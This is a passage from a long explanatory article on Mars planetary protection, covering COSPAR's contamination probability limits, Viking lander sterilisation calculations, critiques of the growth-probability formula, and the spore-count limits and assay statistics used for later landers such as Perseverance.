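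The old limit of one in ten thousand and the new limit of one in a thousand apply to different events, although Tennen treats the move between them as a tenfold change. On Sagan and Coleman's inputs, 667 landers that just met the 1964 limit would together have had about a 0.7-in-a-thousand chance of contaminating Mars, and 30 flybys and orbiters at their own limit would have added 0.9 in a thousand. The old limits therefore allowed a total of about 1.6 in a thousand, so the new total of one in a thousand was slightly stricter.

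The main change was in who calculated the limit for each spacecraft. In 1964 COSPAR had set it in advance, based on a guess about the number of flights. With a limit on the total risk, agencies could divide it among their spacecraft themselves and revise the division whenever their plans changed.

### From a planet's total to a mission's allocation

Each spacefaring country received a fraction of the total and divided it among its own missions. In the United States this was the job of NASA's planetary quarantine officer, who issued every flight project with an allocation, the highest probability of contamination (Pc) that the mission could have. Hall lists the American allocations, which for Mars were:

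| Spacecraft | Allocation for each |
|---|---|
| Mariner 3 and 4 | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| Mariner 6 and 7 | 3 in 100,000 |
| Mariner 8 and 9 | 7.1 in 100,000 |
| Viking 1 and 2 | 10 in 100,000 |

The eight allocations add up to about 49 in 100,000, about half of the world's total of 100. Without Mariner 3 and 4, which flew in 1964, before the period of biological exploration began, the sum is 40. Mariner 8 fell into the Atlantic, so NASA could have taken its share back. The American share of the Mars total was therefore probably between a third and a half, and the two Vikings used 20 percent of the twenty-year total for all countries.

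If every mission keeps to its allocation and the allocations add up to one in a thousand, the chance that at least one mission causes contamination is at most one in a thousand. This is true whether or not the missions' risks are connected, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

The weak point of this division is that it works only if every mission keeps to its share. NASA could not refuse the Soviet Union a launch permit, as *Planetary Contamination II* had pointed out in 1967. It could only estimate how much of the budget Soviet missions had used. Schalkowsky, who worked for the contractor Exotech, mentioned the Vienna meeting while estimating how much the Soviet probe Venus 3, launched in November 1965 to deliver a capsule, might have contaminated Venus. NASA also based the division on COSPAR's forecast of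 how many flights could cause contamination. If that forecast had been too low, later missions would have had no budget left.

Hall says that the American method favoured flybys and orbiters over landers. A flyby with a generous allocation could often meet it through reliable guidance alone and avoid the cost of decontamination. Landers needed decontamination anyway, so a stricter limit required only a little more heating, as long as their parts could withstand it. Viking's larger allocation is consistent with this method, because each Viking spacecraft consisted of an orbiter and a lander that shared it.

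### Dividing the Viking allocation again

Wolfson (1977), in *Post Viking Planetary Protection Requirements Study*, describes how the project divided its contamination limit of one in ten thousand per spacecraft. Wolfson had worked on Viking and wrote the study for Exotech. Engineers listed every way the spacecraft could bring organisms to Mars and gave each a share of that limit. The list included the Centaur rocket stage, the orbiter, both halves of the bioshield (the sealed capsule around the lander), matter that the spacecraft shed or vented, the lander itself, and any microbes that got onto the lander after it was sterilised.

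The engineers assumed that any large unsterilised object that hit Mars would contaminate it, so they had to show only that an impact was unlikely enough. They did this by aiming the rocket stage and the bioshield's cap away from the planet and by choosing orbits that would last. These calculations used no estimate of growth. The lander was meant to touch the surface, so its Pc depended directly on how many organisms it carried and on Pg.

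NASA's formula for the lander was a longer version of Sagan and Coleman's. For each group of organisms, Hall multiplies the number present at launch by the chances that one of them:

- survives the stresses of space travel;
- survives ultraviolet radiation on the way;
- survives entry into the atmosphere;
- gets out of the spacecraft alive;
- grows and spreads on the planet.

The sum over all groups is the lander's Pc.

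### One lander through the calculation

The project sterilised each lander in two steps. Manufacturers first heated the components to kill microbes buried inside them, which shortened the final treatment. Technicians then sealed the assembled lander in its bioshield and heated it to about 112°C for some 40 hours.

The insulation meant to protect the lander from the cold Martian night also kept heat out of its interior. The outer parts would have baked for far too long while the inner ones warmed up, so the project blew hot nitrogen inside and ran heat through the coolant lines of the lander's nuclear generators. Engineers took about 500 temperature measurements on a test model to find the coldest point of each component. Wolfson recalls that the margins for error were very small because the people responsible for the hardware wanted no extra heat and those responsible for quarantine feared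 too little.

A simplified calculation shows how the numbers fitted together. According to the National Academies, a Viking lander could carry at most 300,000 spores on its surfaces before the final heating, and the heating counted as a reduction by a factor of 10,000. Suppose that all the survivors reach Mars alive and get out. NASA's value of Pg for Viking was one in a million. Then:

300,000 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻⁵

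The heating leaves 30 spores, and they give the lander a Pc of 3 in 100,000.

Organisms sealed inside solid material were more numerous but much less likely to escape. North, Judd and Pezier (1974), in *Methodology for Assessing the Probability of Contaminating Mars*, expected about 20,000 of them to be alive when the lander arrived. NASA put the chance of release at one in ten thousand for each, which gives:

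20,000 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁶

Together the two groups come to 3.2 in 100,000, about a third of the spacecraft's allocation. The rest was available for the orbiter, the rocket stage and everything else on the project's list.

The release figure rested on better evidence than was available in the 1967 dispute, because Boeing had since measured how easily sealed organisms escape. Its researchers put microbes into pellets of spacecraft material, then smashed some pellets in high-speed impacts and wore others down by sandblasting. The tests did not fully reproduce Martian conditions, since sandblasting differs from a dust storm on Mars, but Hall reports that the results supported NASA's values.

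### Where the growth figure came from

Nobody had measured Pg. The Space Science Board, which advises NASA on behalf of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed it in July 1970. Hall reports that the board recommended a value of one in ten thousand and admitted that its knowledge of Mars was incomplete. A National Academies report written after the Viking landings gives a different account of what seems to be the same review, with a best estimate of 3 in a billion and less than one chance in a thousand that the true value exceeded one in ten thousand. NASA chose one in a million, which lies between that best estimate and the value Hall reports.

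The next table applies all three values to the surface spores alone, again assuming that every living spore gets out. The results can be compared with the spacecraft's 10 in 100,000.

| Pg | Pc without final heating | Pc with final heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically certain | 300 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 26,000 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 3 in a billion | 90 in 100,000 | 0.009 in 100,000 |

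At the highest value of Pg, even a heated lander exceeds the limit by a factor of thirty, while at the lowest it falls below the limit by a factor of more than a thousand. NASA's choice of Pg therefore determined whether Viking complied, and no hardware test could have corrected a mistake in it.

NASA's value for Pg, one in a million, was more than 300 times the best estimate of 3 in a billion, but accounting for uncertainty removes much of that margin. The formula should use the average of all the values Pg might have, each weighted by its probability. If there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that Pg was as high as one in ten thousand, that possibility alone would add 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ to the average, over thirty times the best estimate. NASA's value would then have been about ten times the average.

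### Why the project would have heated the lander anyway

Early in the programme, NASA discussed lowering Pg to one in a billion. Wolfson reports that the project studied the consequences and found that quarantine would no longer require heating the whole lander. The project decided to heat it even if NASA made the change, but in the end NASA did not.

The reason was an instrument that looked for living things in Martian soil. Its scientists required that the chance of contaminating the experiment be below one in a million. They set Pg to 1 in and near the instrument, because a microbe from Earth would find the nutrients meant for Martian ones there. The instrument therefore had its own heat treatment, at about 120°C for 54 hours, before it went into the lander. Keeping out microbes from an unheated lander would have required much more elaborate precautions.

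The lander also had to be kept clean after heating. The bioshield held sterile nitrogen at slightly raised pressure, so that any leak blew outwards. A filtered vent protected it during launch, when the pressure briefly reversed. The bioshield's cap came off early in the flight, so the spacecraft later rolled 180 degrees on its way down from orbit to expose all sides of the lander to the Sun's ultraviolet light.

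So given NASA's value for Pg, the one-in-a-thousand total was a sufficient reason to heat the landers, but not a necessary one. This also makes it hard to say how much the total added to Viking's cost. Wolfson mentions more than a decade of resistance to heat sterilisation on grounds of cost and reliability but gives no figure. The U.S. Congress heard in 1974 that the whole Viking project would cost more than $1 billion and that technical problems with the lander had raised the bill. Neither source gives a separate cost for heating, and part of that cost would belong to the biology experiment anyway.

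### Harrison and North's objection: one planet, many organisms

Harrison and North of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) presented their criticism of the formula at a NASA seminar in January 1973. They objected to the multiplication itself, whereas earlier critics had mostly disputed the numbers that went into it.

If *m* is the expected number of organisms that get out, the formula gives Pc ≈ m × Pg. This treats each organism as an independent trial. Suppose a hundred organisms get out and the first 99 die. If the trials are independent, a biologist who learns this should not change her estimate of the last one's chances. But she is uncertain about those chances mainly because she does not know what Mars is like, and she can learn a good deal about Mars from the 99 deaths.

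Harrison and North illustrate the point with an extreme case. Suppose that Mars is either so hostile that no Earth organism can survive there or so hospitable that every one of them will grow and spread. A scientist gives the hospitable Mars a probability of one in ten thousand. For a single organism, Pg is then also one in ten thousand, and the formula gives the right answer. If a hundred organisms get out, the formula gives one in a hundred. The correct answer is still one in ten thousand, because the other 99 cannot make Mars any more hospitable. In this case:

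Pc = (probability that at least one living organism gets out) × 1/10,000

They expect the truth to lie between this case and full independence. One of their curves starts at one in ten thousand for a single organism and levels off at one in a hundred, the chance that anything from Earth could contaminate Mars. A simple way to get such a curve is to assume that Mars has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being habitable and that, if it is, each organism has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of spreading. The table compares the three assumptions.

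| Organisms released | Formula | Mars suits all or none | Intermediate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 160 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The formula's last entry is too high even for independent organisms, whose combined chance would be 63 percent, because the simple product is accurate only when it is small. For larger releases it exceeds 1, which no probability can do. The size of the error in the table also depends on how the organisms' outcomes are correlated. At a hundred organisms, the formula overstates the risk a hundredfold in the all-or-none case but by only about 60 percent in the intermediate one.

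The objection also affects decisions about sterilisation. By the formula, heating that cuts 300,000 spores to 30 makes a lander 10,000 times safer. But if Mars suits either all of the spores or none of them, and some of the 30 are certain to get out, the same heating achieves nothing, because one survivor does as much harm as 300,000. Treatment then helps only if it makes even one organism unlikely to get out alive. How much an agency should pay for each tenfold reduction therefore depends on an assumption about Mars that NASA built into its formula without stating it.

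### The thumbtack comparison

Harrison and North used a thumbtack to show that the problem had nothing to do with microbes. Someone is about to drop a tack on a flat surface, where it will land in one of two positions, "heads" or "tails". You have never seen this done, and you judge the chance of heads on one toss to be a half. What is the chance of ten heads in ten tosses?

People who agree that the probability of heads on one toss of this tack is a half can still disagree about the probability of ten heads in a row. Someone who has tossed it for months and knows that it lands heads exactly half the time will multiply a half by itself ten times and get 1 in 1,024. Someone who has heard from a friend that the tack always falls the same way, but not which way, will say a half for ten heads too. If you know nothing about the tack and think every long-run proportion of heads is equally likely,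 your answer should be 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

In the comparison, each toss is an organism, heads means it dies and tails means it spreads. Mars stays clean only if every toss comes up heads. Let φ be the fraction of organisms that would die if a great many reached Mars. Nobody knows φ, so each possible value is given a probability. The chance that all *n* organisms die is the average of φⁿ over those values, weighted by their probabilities. Sagan and Coleman's formula in effect averages φ first and then raises the result to the power *n*.

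The first of these averages is never smaller than the second. Uncertainty about the planet therefore raises the chance that every organism dies, so the formula, if anything, overstates the chance of contamination, provided that Pg is a true average for the organisms that get out.

### When ignoring dependence understates the risk

That proviso fails if the number of organisms released is related to their chances of growing. Harrison and North give the example of a crash. If a scientist learns that a thousand organisms got out instead of ten, she may suspect that the lander hit the ground hard. A lander that hits hard has probably also missed its target, so one meant to land near the equator may have ended up near the poles, where most scientists thought liquid water was most likely, if Mars had any.

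Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Let a lander have a 99 percent chance of a soft landing that releases 10 organisms in a dry place, where each has a one-in-a-billion chance of growth. Otherwise it crashes near polar water, releasing 1,000 organisms with a chance of one in 100,000 each. The average release is about 20 organisms, and the average Pg over the two kinds of landing is about one in ten million. Their product is 2 in a million. But the crash alone contributes:

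0.01 × 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000

The real risk is fifty times what the formula gives, and it uses up a Viking spacecraft's entire allocation. An analyst could avoid the error by averaging Pg over organisms instead of landings, since half the organisms in this example come from crashes. NASA's definition used neither average. Hall defines Pg as the chance that an organism landing at random on the planet will grow, but a crashed lander does not scatter its microbes at random.

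Ignoring dependence is also dangerous wherever harm requires several things to go wrong together. The tack example shows this if heads means that a safeguard fails. Ten safeguards that each fail half the time will all fail once in 1,024 cases if they are independent, but in half of all cases if they share a single flaw. Contamination of Mars is the opposite kind of problem, because only one of many microbes has to succeed. An analyst has to know which kind of problem she has before calling an assumption of independence cautious.

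### A probability or an index

Harrison and North proposed splitting the problem until the remaining pieces were independent. An analyst would first list the possible landings, by place and speed, and give each a probability. For each kind of landing, she would estimate how many organisms would escape and how the chance of contamination rises with their number. If experts still thought the organisms' fates were linked, she could split the problem further, for instance by whether there is liquid water near the landing site. Experts would then have to judge only probabilities of a familiar size, and those who disagreed could find out whether the dispute was about water, wind or radiation.

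They also considered a defence of the existing formula. COSPAR may have meant its limit to apply only to the number that the formula produces, not to the actual probability of contaminating Mars. NASA's procedure would then have complied. But that number would be, in their words, "just one of many possible numerical indices" of the threat, important only because an international agreement had adopted it.

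An index can still rank two landers by cleanliness and give engineers a fixed target. But a government cannot use it to decide whether a cleaner spacecraft is worth the money, since that requires multiplying the loss from contamination by a real probability. Steg and Cornell's calculation of when to delay a mission, for example, makes no sense if the contamination figure is only an index.

### SRI's reassessment of the Viking landers

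NASA then paid SRI to find a better method and try it on Viking. North and colleagues presented the result at COSPAR's meeting in São Paulo in June 1974, a year before the launches. They now objected mainly to NASA's use of a single Pg for a randomly chosen organism, regardless of its species or how it got out.

Their model has four parts. The first estimates how many organisms of each type are alive on each part of the lander when it reaches Mars. The second covers whether the landing is hard or soft and how organisms get out. The third follows them across Mars in a series of steps, each with a probability, in which an organism can move, die from ultraviolet light or reach usable water. The fourth covers whether an organism that has reached water can reproduce there.

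That final requirement excludes most microbes. Mars has almost no oxygen, so the organism must be able to live without it. It must also find nutrients, and it must reproduce at about 0°C or below, because North and colleagues thought usable water was unlikely to exist at much higher temperatures.

The model distinguishes three ways out of the lander. Multiplying the expected number of organisms by the chance of growth for each gives the following:

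| How organisms get out | Expected number | Chance of growth for each | Contribution to Pc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander presses them into the soil | 0.045 | 28 in a million | 1.3 in a million |
| Windblown dust wears away the lander | 14.9 | 0.28 in a million | 4.2 in a million |
| Vibration or heat shakes them off | 0.11 | 5.3 in a million | 0.6 in a million |
| All | about 15 | | about 6 in a million |

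An organism in the soil is a hundred times more likely to grow than one carried off by a dust storm, because the soil shields it from ultraviolet light. Erosion still accounts for about 70 percent of the risk because it releases so many more organisms. Of the 15 that get out, the model's expected number reaching usable water is only 0.0012, and about one in 200 of those would reproduce.

SRI's figure of 6 in a million for each lander is about a sixteenth of the spacecraft's allocation. The new method accounts for only part of this margin. Fifteen organisms at NASA's Pg of one in a million would give 15 in a million, so the added detail lowered the estimate by a factor of only 2.5. The practical gain was in learning which uncertainties mattered most, namely whether Mars had usable water, how deadly the journey was, and whether the microbes could tolerate the conditions there and find food.

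Laboratories could have worked on some of this. North and colleagues suggested testing whether microbes that survive the heating can reproduce in Martian conditions, given water and shelter from ultraviolet light. In the 1960s, Exotech's *Critique* had raised the same doubt about heat-damaged spores, but researchers paid it little attention until shortly before 1974.

The reassessment did not fully answer the objection that had prompted it. Its four parts are linked by *expected numbers* of organisms, and the final result is the expected number that reproduce on Mars. North and colleagues treat this as a probability because it is much smaller than 1, but that is not enough if the organisms share a planet, since they may grow or fail together. In the all-or-none example with a hundred organisms, the expected number that grow is one in a hundred, while the probability that any grow is one in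 ten thousand. The error again overstates the risk to Mars, by at most a factor of 15 if about 15 organisms get out.

North and colleagues also counted the planet as contaminated as soon as one organism reproduced. Harrison and North had required organisms to spread over a significant fraction of the planet, which is less likely. For both reasons, 6 in a million is better read as an upper limit, but only if one accepts the model's inputs.

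North and colleagues varied 16 inputs to see how new information might change the estimate of 6 in a million. They found a 50 percent chance that it would fall below one in a million and a chance of a few percent that it would rise above the limit of one in ten thousand. A consistent estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, so a 3 percent chance of ending up at one in ten thousand or more accounts for at least 3 of the 6 in a million. Half or more of Viking's calculated risk may therefore have come from the unlikely case in which the experts were badly wrong about Mars, and rather little from the conditions they thought most probable.

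North and colleagues recommended that NASA stop using a single Pg and distinguish between kinds of organism and ways of release. NASA kept the single value, which for Mars was still one in a million when the National Academies reviewed quarantine policy after the landings.

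## Spore counts: the measurable substitute used for Mars landers

Project teams for Mars landers after Viking had to show that the spacecraft carried few enough spores, instead of showing that the probability of contamination (Pc) was small enough. Technicians can count spores on the hardware before launch, but nobody could check NASA's one-in-a-million value for the probability of growth (Pg).

### How Viking's cleanliness became the limit

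In 1992 a committee of the National Academies recommended that a lander without instruments to detect life be at least as clean as Viking had been before its final heat sterilization, and that a lander with such instruments be as clean as Viking had been afterwards. COSPAR adopted both standards, and in 2002 it extended the stricter one to landers that enter "special regions", the parts of Mars where Earth microbes are likely to multiply. At first COSPAR's rule for ordinary landers gave no number and referred only to "Viking lander pre-sterilization levels".

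The committee did not expect Earth microbes to spread on Mars, but it kept the cleaning requirement because contamination from earlier missions might produce false results in the life-detection instruments of later ones. A Viking lander could carry at most 300,000 spores before the heating that made it acceptable. Most later landers skipped that heating, so 300,000 spores became their final limit.

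COSPAR now states the limits as numbers:

| Limit | What it covers | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 spores per square metre | Average on the surfaces of any Mars lander | Viking 1's measured density |
| 300,000 spores | All the surfaces of any Mars lander | Viking's limit before heating |
| 500,000 spores | Surfaces, joints and the insides of materials | The surface limit plus about 200,000 for hidden spores |
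| 30 spores | Surfaces of a lander that looks for life or enters a special region, or only of the parts that handle samples or touch the region | 300,000 divided by 10,000 |

According to NASA's handbook, before heating, Viking 1 had about 254,000 spores on its surfaces, 1,470 between joined parts and 155,000 inside materials, about 410,000 in all. Viking 2 had 201,000 on its surfaces. The handbook gives two densities for Viking 1, 317 and 160 spores per square metre. The lower figure is probably the raw version of the higher one, because the Viking team doubled its raw counts to allow for swabs that picked up only half the spores, and twice 160 is 320. At 317 spores per square metre, Viking 1 would have narrowly failed today's density limit.

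COSPAR gives a different origin for the spore limits, but the Viking measurements explain them better. A note in COSPAR's policy traces the limits to a probability-based approach that aimed at a one-in-ten-thousand probability "of suitable growth conditions at Mars". It is hard to derive 300,000 from this. If each spore had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of growing, 300,000 of them would be expected to start 30 colonies. If the figure is instead the chance that Mars suits any of them, as in Harrison and North's all-or-none case, Pc stays below one in ten thousand however many spores land, so no count is needed.

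Neither agency derives the 500,000 total. In 2006 the National Academies explained that NASA expected organisms inside a material to stay there in a normal landing, so it set no number for them unless the hardware would hit the ground hard, as a discarded heat shield does. COSPAR (2021) applied the 500,000 total to orbiters that might crash, and the current policy applies it to landers too. For heated landers that might crash in a special region, the 2021 policy allowed 30 spores on the surface plus 200,000 elsewhere. The 200,000 looks like Viking 1's hidden spores, rounded up. For the same case NASA allowed only 15,000 spores in total, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Bioburden Requirements for Mars Missions* (2021). COSPAR's limit was thus thirteen times NASA's, although both allowed 30 spores on surfaces.

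### From a swab to a number of spores

The European Space Agency (ESA) and NASA use similar versions of the standard assay, in which technicians wipe a surface, heat the sample to 80°C and count the colonies that grow within 72 hours. The *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) describes the sampling and laboratory work behind ESA's calculations. A swab covers 25 cm² and a polyester wipe about a square metre. One person rubs the swab or wipe over the surface in three directions while an assistant records and photographs the spot. In the laboratory, a technician shakes it in liquid and applies ultrasound to loosen the spores. After heating the sample, the technician puts only part of the liquid on nutrient plates, four fifths for a swab and about a quarter for a wipe.

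Unused swabs and wipes go through the same steps, to reveal any microbes that come from the people or the laboratory.

Each colony stands for more than one spore, because some spores stay on the spacecraft or the swab and others are in the liquid that never reached a plate. The correction is:

density = colonies ÷ (area sampled × recovery efficiency × fraction of liquid plated)

ESA sets the recovery efficiency at 0.45 for its swabs and 0.2 for its wipes. One colony from a swab counts as 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.8), or about 2.8 spores, and one from a wipe counts as 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.25), or 20 spores. The total spore count is the density multiplied by the whole area of the hardware, most of which was not sampled.

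In one of ESA's examples, technicians sampled 6.48 m² of a 25.89 m² insulation blanket and calculated a density of 73.7 spores per square metre, or 1,909 spores on the whole blanket. If nearly all the samples were wipes, that total is based on about 24 colonies.

Often there are no colonies to scale up. On Mars 2020, the Perseverance rover's mission, engineers counted one spore for any group of samples whose plates were all blank (Cooper, Shirey and colleagues, 2022, *Mars 2020 Mission Planetary Protection Implementation and Lessons Learned*). The next table applies this rule and ESA's correction factors to three invented pieces of hardware.

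| Hardware | Whole area | Area sampled | Colonies | Spores per m² | Total spores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 20 m² | 4 m², with 4 wipes | 3 | 15 | 300 |
| Panel B | 20 m² | 4 m², with 4 wipes | 0, counted as 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Bracket | 0.1 m² | 0.0125 m², with 5 swabs | 0, counted as 1 | 222 | 22 |

For panel A, the four wipes recover as many spores as a perfect method would from an effective area of 4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.2 m². Three colonies divided by 0.2 m² is 15 per square metre, and 15 × 20 is 300. The bracket has the highest density in the table, even though no spores were found on it, because its effective area is only 0.0045 m². The same blank result from one swab instead of five would give 1,111 spores per square metre, nearly four times the limit.

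The rule for zeros can underestimate the spores on a single panel. It counts a blank panel B as 100 spores, but by the rule of three, a blank result there is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with up to three expected colonies, or 300 spores. Over many panels, the rule overestimates the total. For fifty blank panels like B, it gives 5,000 spores, whereas the combined data rule out more than about 300 on all fifty together. Chance also affects positive counts, so three colonies on panel A are compatible with about 60 to 880 spores.

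### Why nobody counts to thirty

By the same arithmetic, no team could verify the limit of 30 by sampling. If a lander had 1,000 m² of surface and exactly 30 spores, and technicians wiped a fifth of the surface, the wipes would pass over about six spores and yield 0.3 colonies on average, so the most likely result would be no colonies. Counting that result as one spore gives an estimate of 100 spores for the lander, so even a sterile lander would appear to exceed the limit.

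COSPAR therefore asks for no count at this level. A team shows that the hardware met the ordinary surface limit before treatment, then applies a treatment with a recognised reduction of at least ten thousandfold:

300,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30

COSPAR says the figure accounts for unusually hardy organisms, but it still depends on how well laboratory heating tests predict what happens inside a real lander. Brannen raised the same problem with the 1964 limit.

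### What Perseverance and Curiosity carried

The Perseverance mission, which landed in February 2021, was allowed to carry at most 500,000 spores in total and 300,000 on the hardware meant to land. JPL allotted 41,000 to the rover itself. According to JPL, 500,000 spores would not cover the lens of a typical smartphone camera.

The Mars 2020 team reported 373,000 spores in total, 25.4 percent below the limit, and 38,600 on the landed hardware, 87 percent below its own limit. The team collected over 16,000 biological samples during assembly, according to *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* (Cooper, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Engineers used 11,601 swabs and 2,543 wipes, compared with 3,472 and 1,283 for the Curiosity rover, launched in 2011. They took fewer than half of the Mars 2020 swabs and wipes from hardware that counted towards the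 limits, and used most of the rest to monitor cleanrooms and equipment.

About nine tenths of the 373,000 spores were outside the landed hardware. Many were presumably on or in the heat shield and back shell, which fall to the ground after protecting the lander. JPL expected both to break on impact, so it also counted the organisms inside their materials.

Only part of the total came from counting. Manufacturers had cured the adhesive in the structure of these shells at 177°C or more for 48 hours, which let the project claim the largest reduction NASA allows, a factor of a million. The parachute was heated at 125°C for five hours, for a reduction of a factor of a thousand. The team relied on heating in the Martian atmosphere for the cruise stage, which carried the lander to Mars. Where ESA engineers cannot take samples, they assume a density, such as 10,000 spores per square metre for surfaces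 in an ordinary cleanroom of the grade often used for spacecraft. Such assumptions usually overstate the count. There is less reason to trust the values assumed for spores inside materials, because the National Academies found in 2006 that NASA's came from data older than Viking.

Perseverance counts as a life-detection mission in NASA's scheme, so the 30-spore level also applied, though the project could apply it only to the parts that handle samples. The project heated the assembly that stores the sample tubes at 150°C for 29 hours and protected it from recontamination. Technicians sampled such hardware between two stages of cleaning, before the treatment that its final cleanliness depended on, and used test plates in place of some surfaces they could not touch.

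Technicians often find no spores, as the Curiosity results show. *Application of the ATP assay to rapidly assess cleanliness of spacecraft surfaces* covers 272 standard samples from the spacecraft, of which 22 contained spores. Only three of the 205 swabs did, with one spore each. The spores were unevenly spread. About 3 percent of the samples from the rover and the descent stage contained spores, compared with all six from the heat shield. The mission's average density was 22 spores per square metre, less than a tenth of the limit.

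### What the assay cannot detect

These results count only the heat-resistant, oxygen-breathing bacteria that grow within three days on a nutrient-rich medium at 32°C, and a Mars lander carries many other microbes. The National Academies note that culture methods can miss up to 99 percent of the microbes in a population. *Shock-Impacts and Vibrational g-Forces Can Dislodge Bacillus spp. Spores from Spacecraft Surfaces* cites models in which the total number of microbes aboard is up to a thousand times the spore limit.

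The microbes that the assay misses matter partly because spores are not always the most dangerous. Spores usually survive the heat treatment and the journey best, but the risk also depends on whether a microbe can grow on Mars. North and colleagues had concluded that to do so, it would have to live without oxygen and reproduce at about 0°C or below. A microbe that can grow *only* under such conditions never forms a colony in the standard assay. Two landers with the same spore count could therefore present quite different risks.

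On missions that return samples or look for life, dead microbes and loose DNA from Earth could be mistaken for traces of Martian life. The workshop report *Metagenomic Methods for Addressing NASA's Planetary Protection Policy Requirements on Future Missions* calls the spore assay insufficient on its own for these missions because it detects neither.

### What a checkable limit gains

An engineer can act on a spore count. When samples show that a surface is too dirty, a technician can clean and retest it before the panel is closed. The Mars 2020 team wrote a tool that calculated, for each round of sampling, the number of colonies at which the team should raise the alarm. An error in Pg produces no such warning. Counts can also show that one supplier or cleaning method is worse than another, even if nobody knows what the absolute number means for Mars.

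This benefit depends on keeping the counting method consistent. NASA has used much the same method since the 1970s, so the 38,600 spores on Perseverance's landed hardware can be compared with the 254,000 on Viking 1's surfaces before heating, though only roughly, because the swabs, corrections and rules for handling zero counts differed. Counts from a more sensitive assay would not be comparable with the older ones. If a new method found a hundred times as many organisms, Perseverance's landed hardware would have had a count of 3.86 million and failed its limit without being any dirtier. An agency would then need a new limit, which it could not derive from Viking's records.

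Better statistics can improve the estimates without giving up the old assay. DiNicola, Seuylemezian and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling of recovery efficiency of sampling devices used in planetary protection bioburden*, put drops with known target numbers of spores, from 3 to 400, on steel plates and measured how many NASA's and ESA's swabs and wipes recovered. If each of *n* spores has the same chance θ of ending up as a colony, the chance of *r* colonies is:

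P(r) = [n! ÷ (r! (n − r)!)] × θʳ × (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ

The model also accounts for variation in the number of spores per drop, since a drop meant to contain three may contain one or six. Otherwise an analyst would attribute variation from the pipette to the swab. With θ and its uncertainty known for each device, engineers can compare counts from different swabs and laboratories. The experiments used spores of *Bacillus* bacteria on stainless steel, so applying the results to parachute cloth requires further assumptions.

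Cooper and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method to replace the rule for zeros. It starts from results on similar hardware and updates them with the new samples. Suppose that earlier panels yielded one colony on an effective area of 0.5 m², or 2 spores per square metre. A simple version adds the new data to the old:

panel B: (1 + 0) ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 1.4 spores per m²

bracket: (1 + 0) ÷ (0.5 + 0.0045) = 2.0 spores per m²

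The estimates fall from 100 spores to about 29 for the panel and from 22 to 0.2 for the bracket. The bracket's estimate now depends almost entirely on the panels, which makes sense only if people handled both in the same way. An analyst who applied the record of Curiosity's rover surfaces to its heat shield would have been badly wrong.

Genetic methods can help identify which microbes are aboard, which a spore count does not do. The Mars 2020 team took 1,122 samples, covering 109 m², for a genetic inventory. DNA can show whether an organism belongs to a group that tolerates cold or lives without oxygen, and the organism does not have to be grown in a dish first. But DNA outlasts the cell, so finding it does not prove that anything is alive. NASA describes these methods as still in development. They are most useful alongside the spore count, because the contamination limit is a number of spores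 and a list of species cannot be compared with it.

### The value of Pg inside a fixed count

NASA (2026), in a presentation, places the 500,000-spore limit beneath a broader aim, to control the risk of "harmful contamination". A count can show that a lander meets the limit. Whether it also meets the aim depends on the rest of the contamination equation, which the National Academies write as:

Pc = N₀ × R × P_S × P_I × P_R × Pg

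Here N₀ is the number of organisms aboard before treatment and R is the fraction that remains afterwards. The next three factors are the chances of surviving the journey, reaching the surface and getting out of the spacecraft. The National Academies point out that setting both the acceptable Pc and the cleanliness of the lander implicitly sets a value for Pg.

The table gives that value for a Pc of one in ten thousand, which was the allocation for each Viking spacecraft. It assumes that all organisms that survive treatment reach Mars alive and escape from the spacecraft.

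| Organisms left after treatment | Highest Pg that keeps Pc within 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 in a million |
| 300,000 | 3.3 in 10 billion |
| 500,000 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 300 million, if there are a thousand microbes for every spore | 3.3 in 10 trillion |

With NASA's Pg for Viking, an unheated lander would fail by a wide margin. Today's limit is acceptable on this calculation only if growth on Mars is much less likely than NASA assumed then, as scientists now think, or if few of the spores escape from the lander. If the uncounted microbes, included in the last row, are as able to grow as the spores, Pg must be a thousand times lower still.

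A laboratory can put an upper limit on Pg for a known microbe. In *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for Bio-ISRU Microorganisms*, Nattermann, Stork and colleagues (2026) tested two engineered strains that might one day make materials on Mars. They kept very large numbers of cells without food for 69 days and, separately, with very little available water for 56 days, and saw no growth. For one strain, the rule of three gave upper limits of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. They multiplied these to get 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴, which is valid only if starvation and dryness stop growth independently. They acknowledge that this approach does not work for microbes carried accidentally on an ordinary lander, because nobody can know Pg for a mixture of unidentified microbes; the standard assay supplies only N₀.

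The limit of 30 spores is hardest to defend as a limit on risk in the special regions, where COSPAR expects Earth organisms to be able to replicate. Nattermann and colleagues read the policy as setting Pg to 1 there, which would mean that 30 spores make contamination almost certain unless nearly all of them stay on the spacecraft. The limit would be justified only if the real Pg for these spores were about three in a million or lower. It could be far below 1, since most survivors of the heating arguably need warmth and oxygen, but COSPAR's policy contains no estimate showing that it is that low. The number is easier to explain as the result of Viking's heat treatment, which gave 30 regardless of conditions at the landing site.

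## Mars without a probability limit from 1984, and its return in 2026

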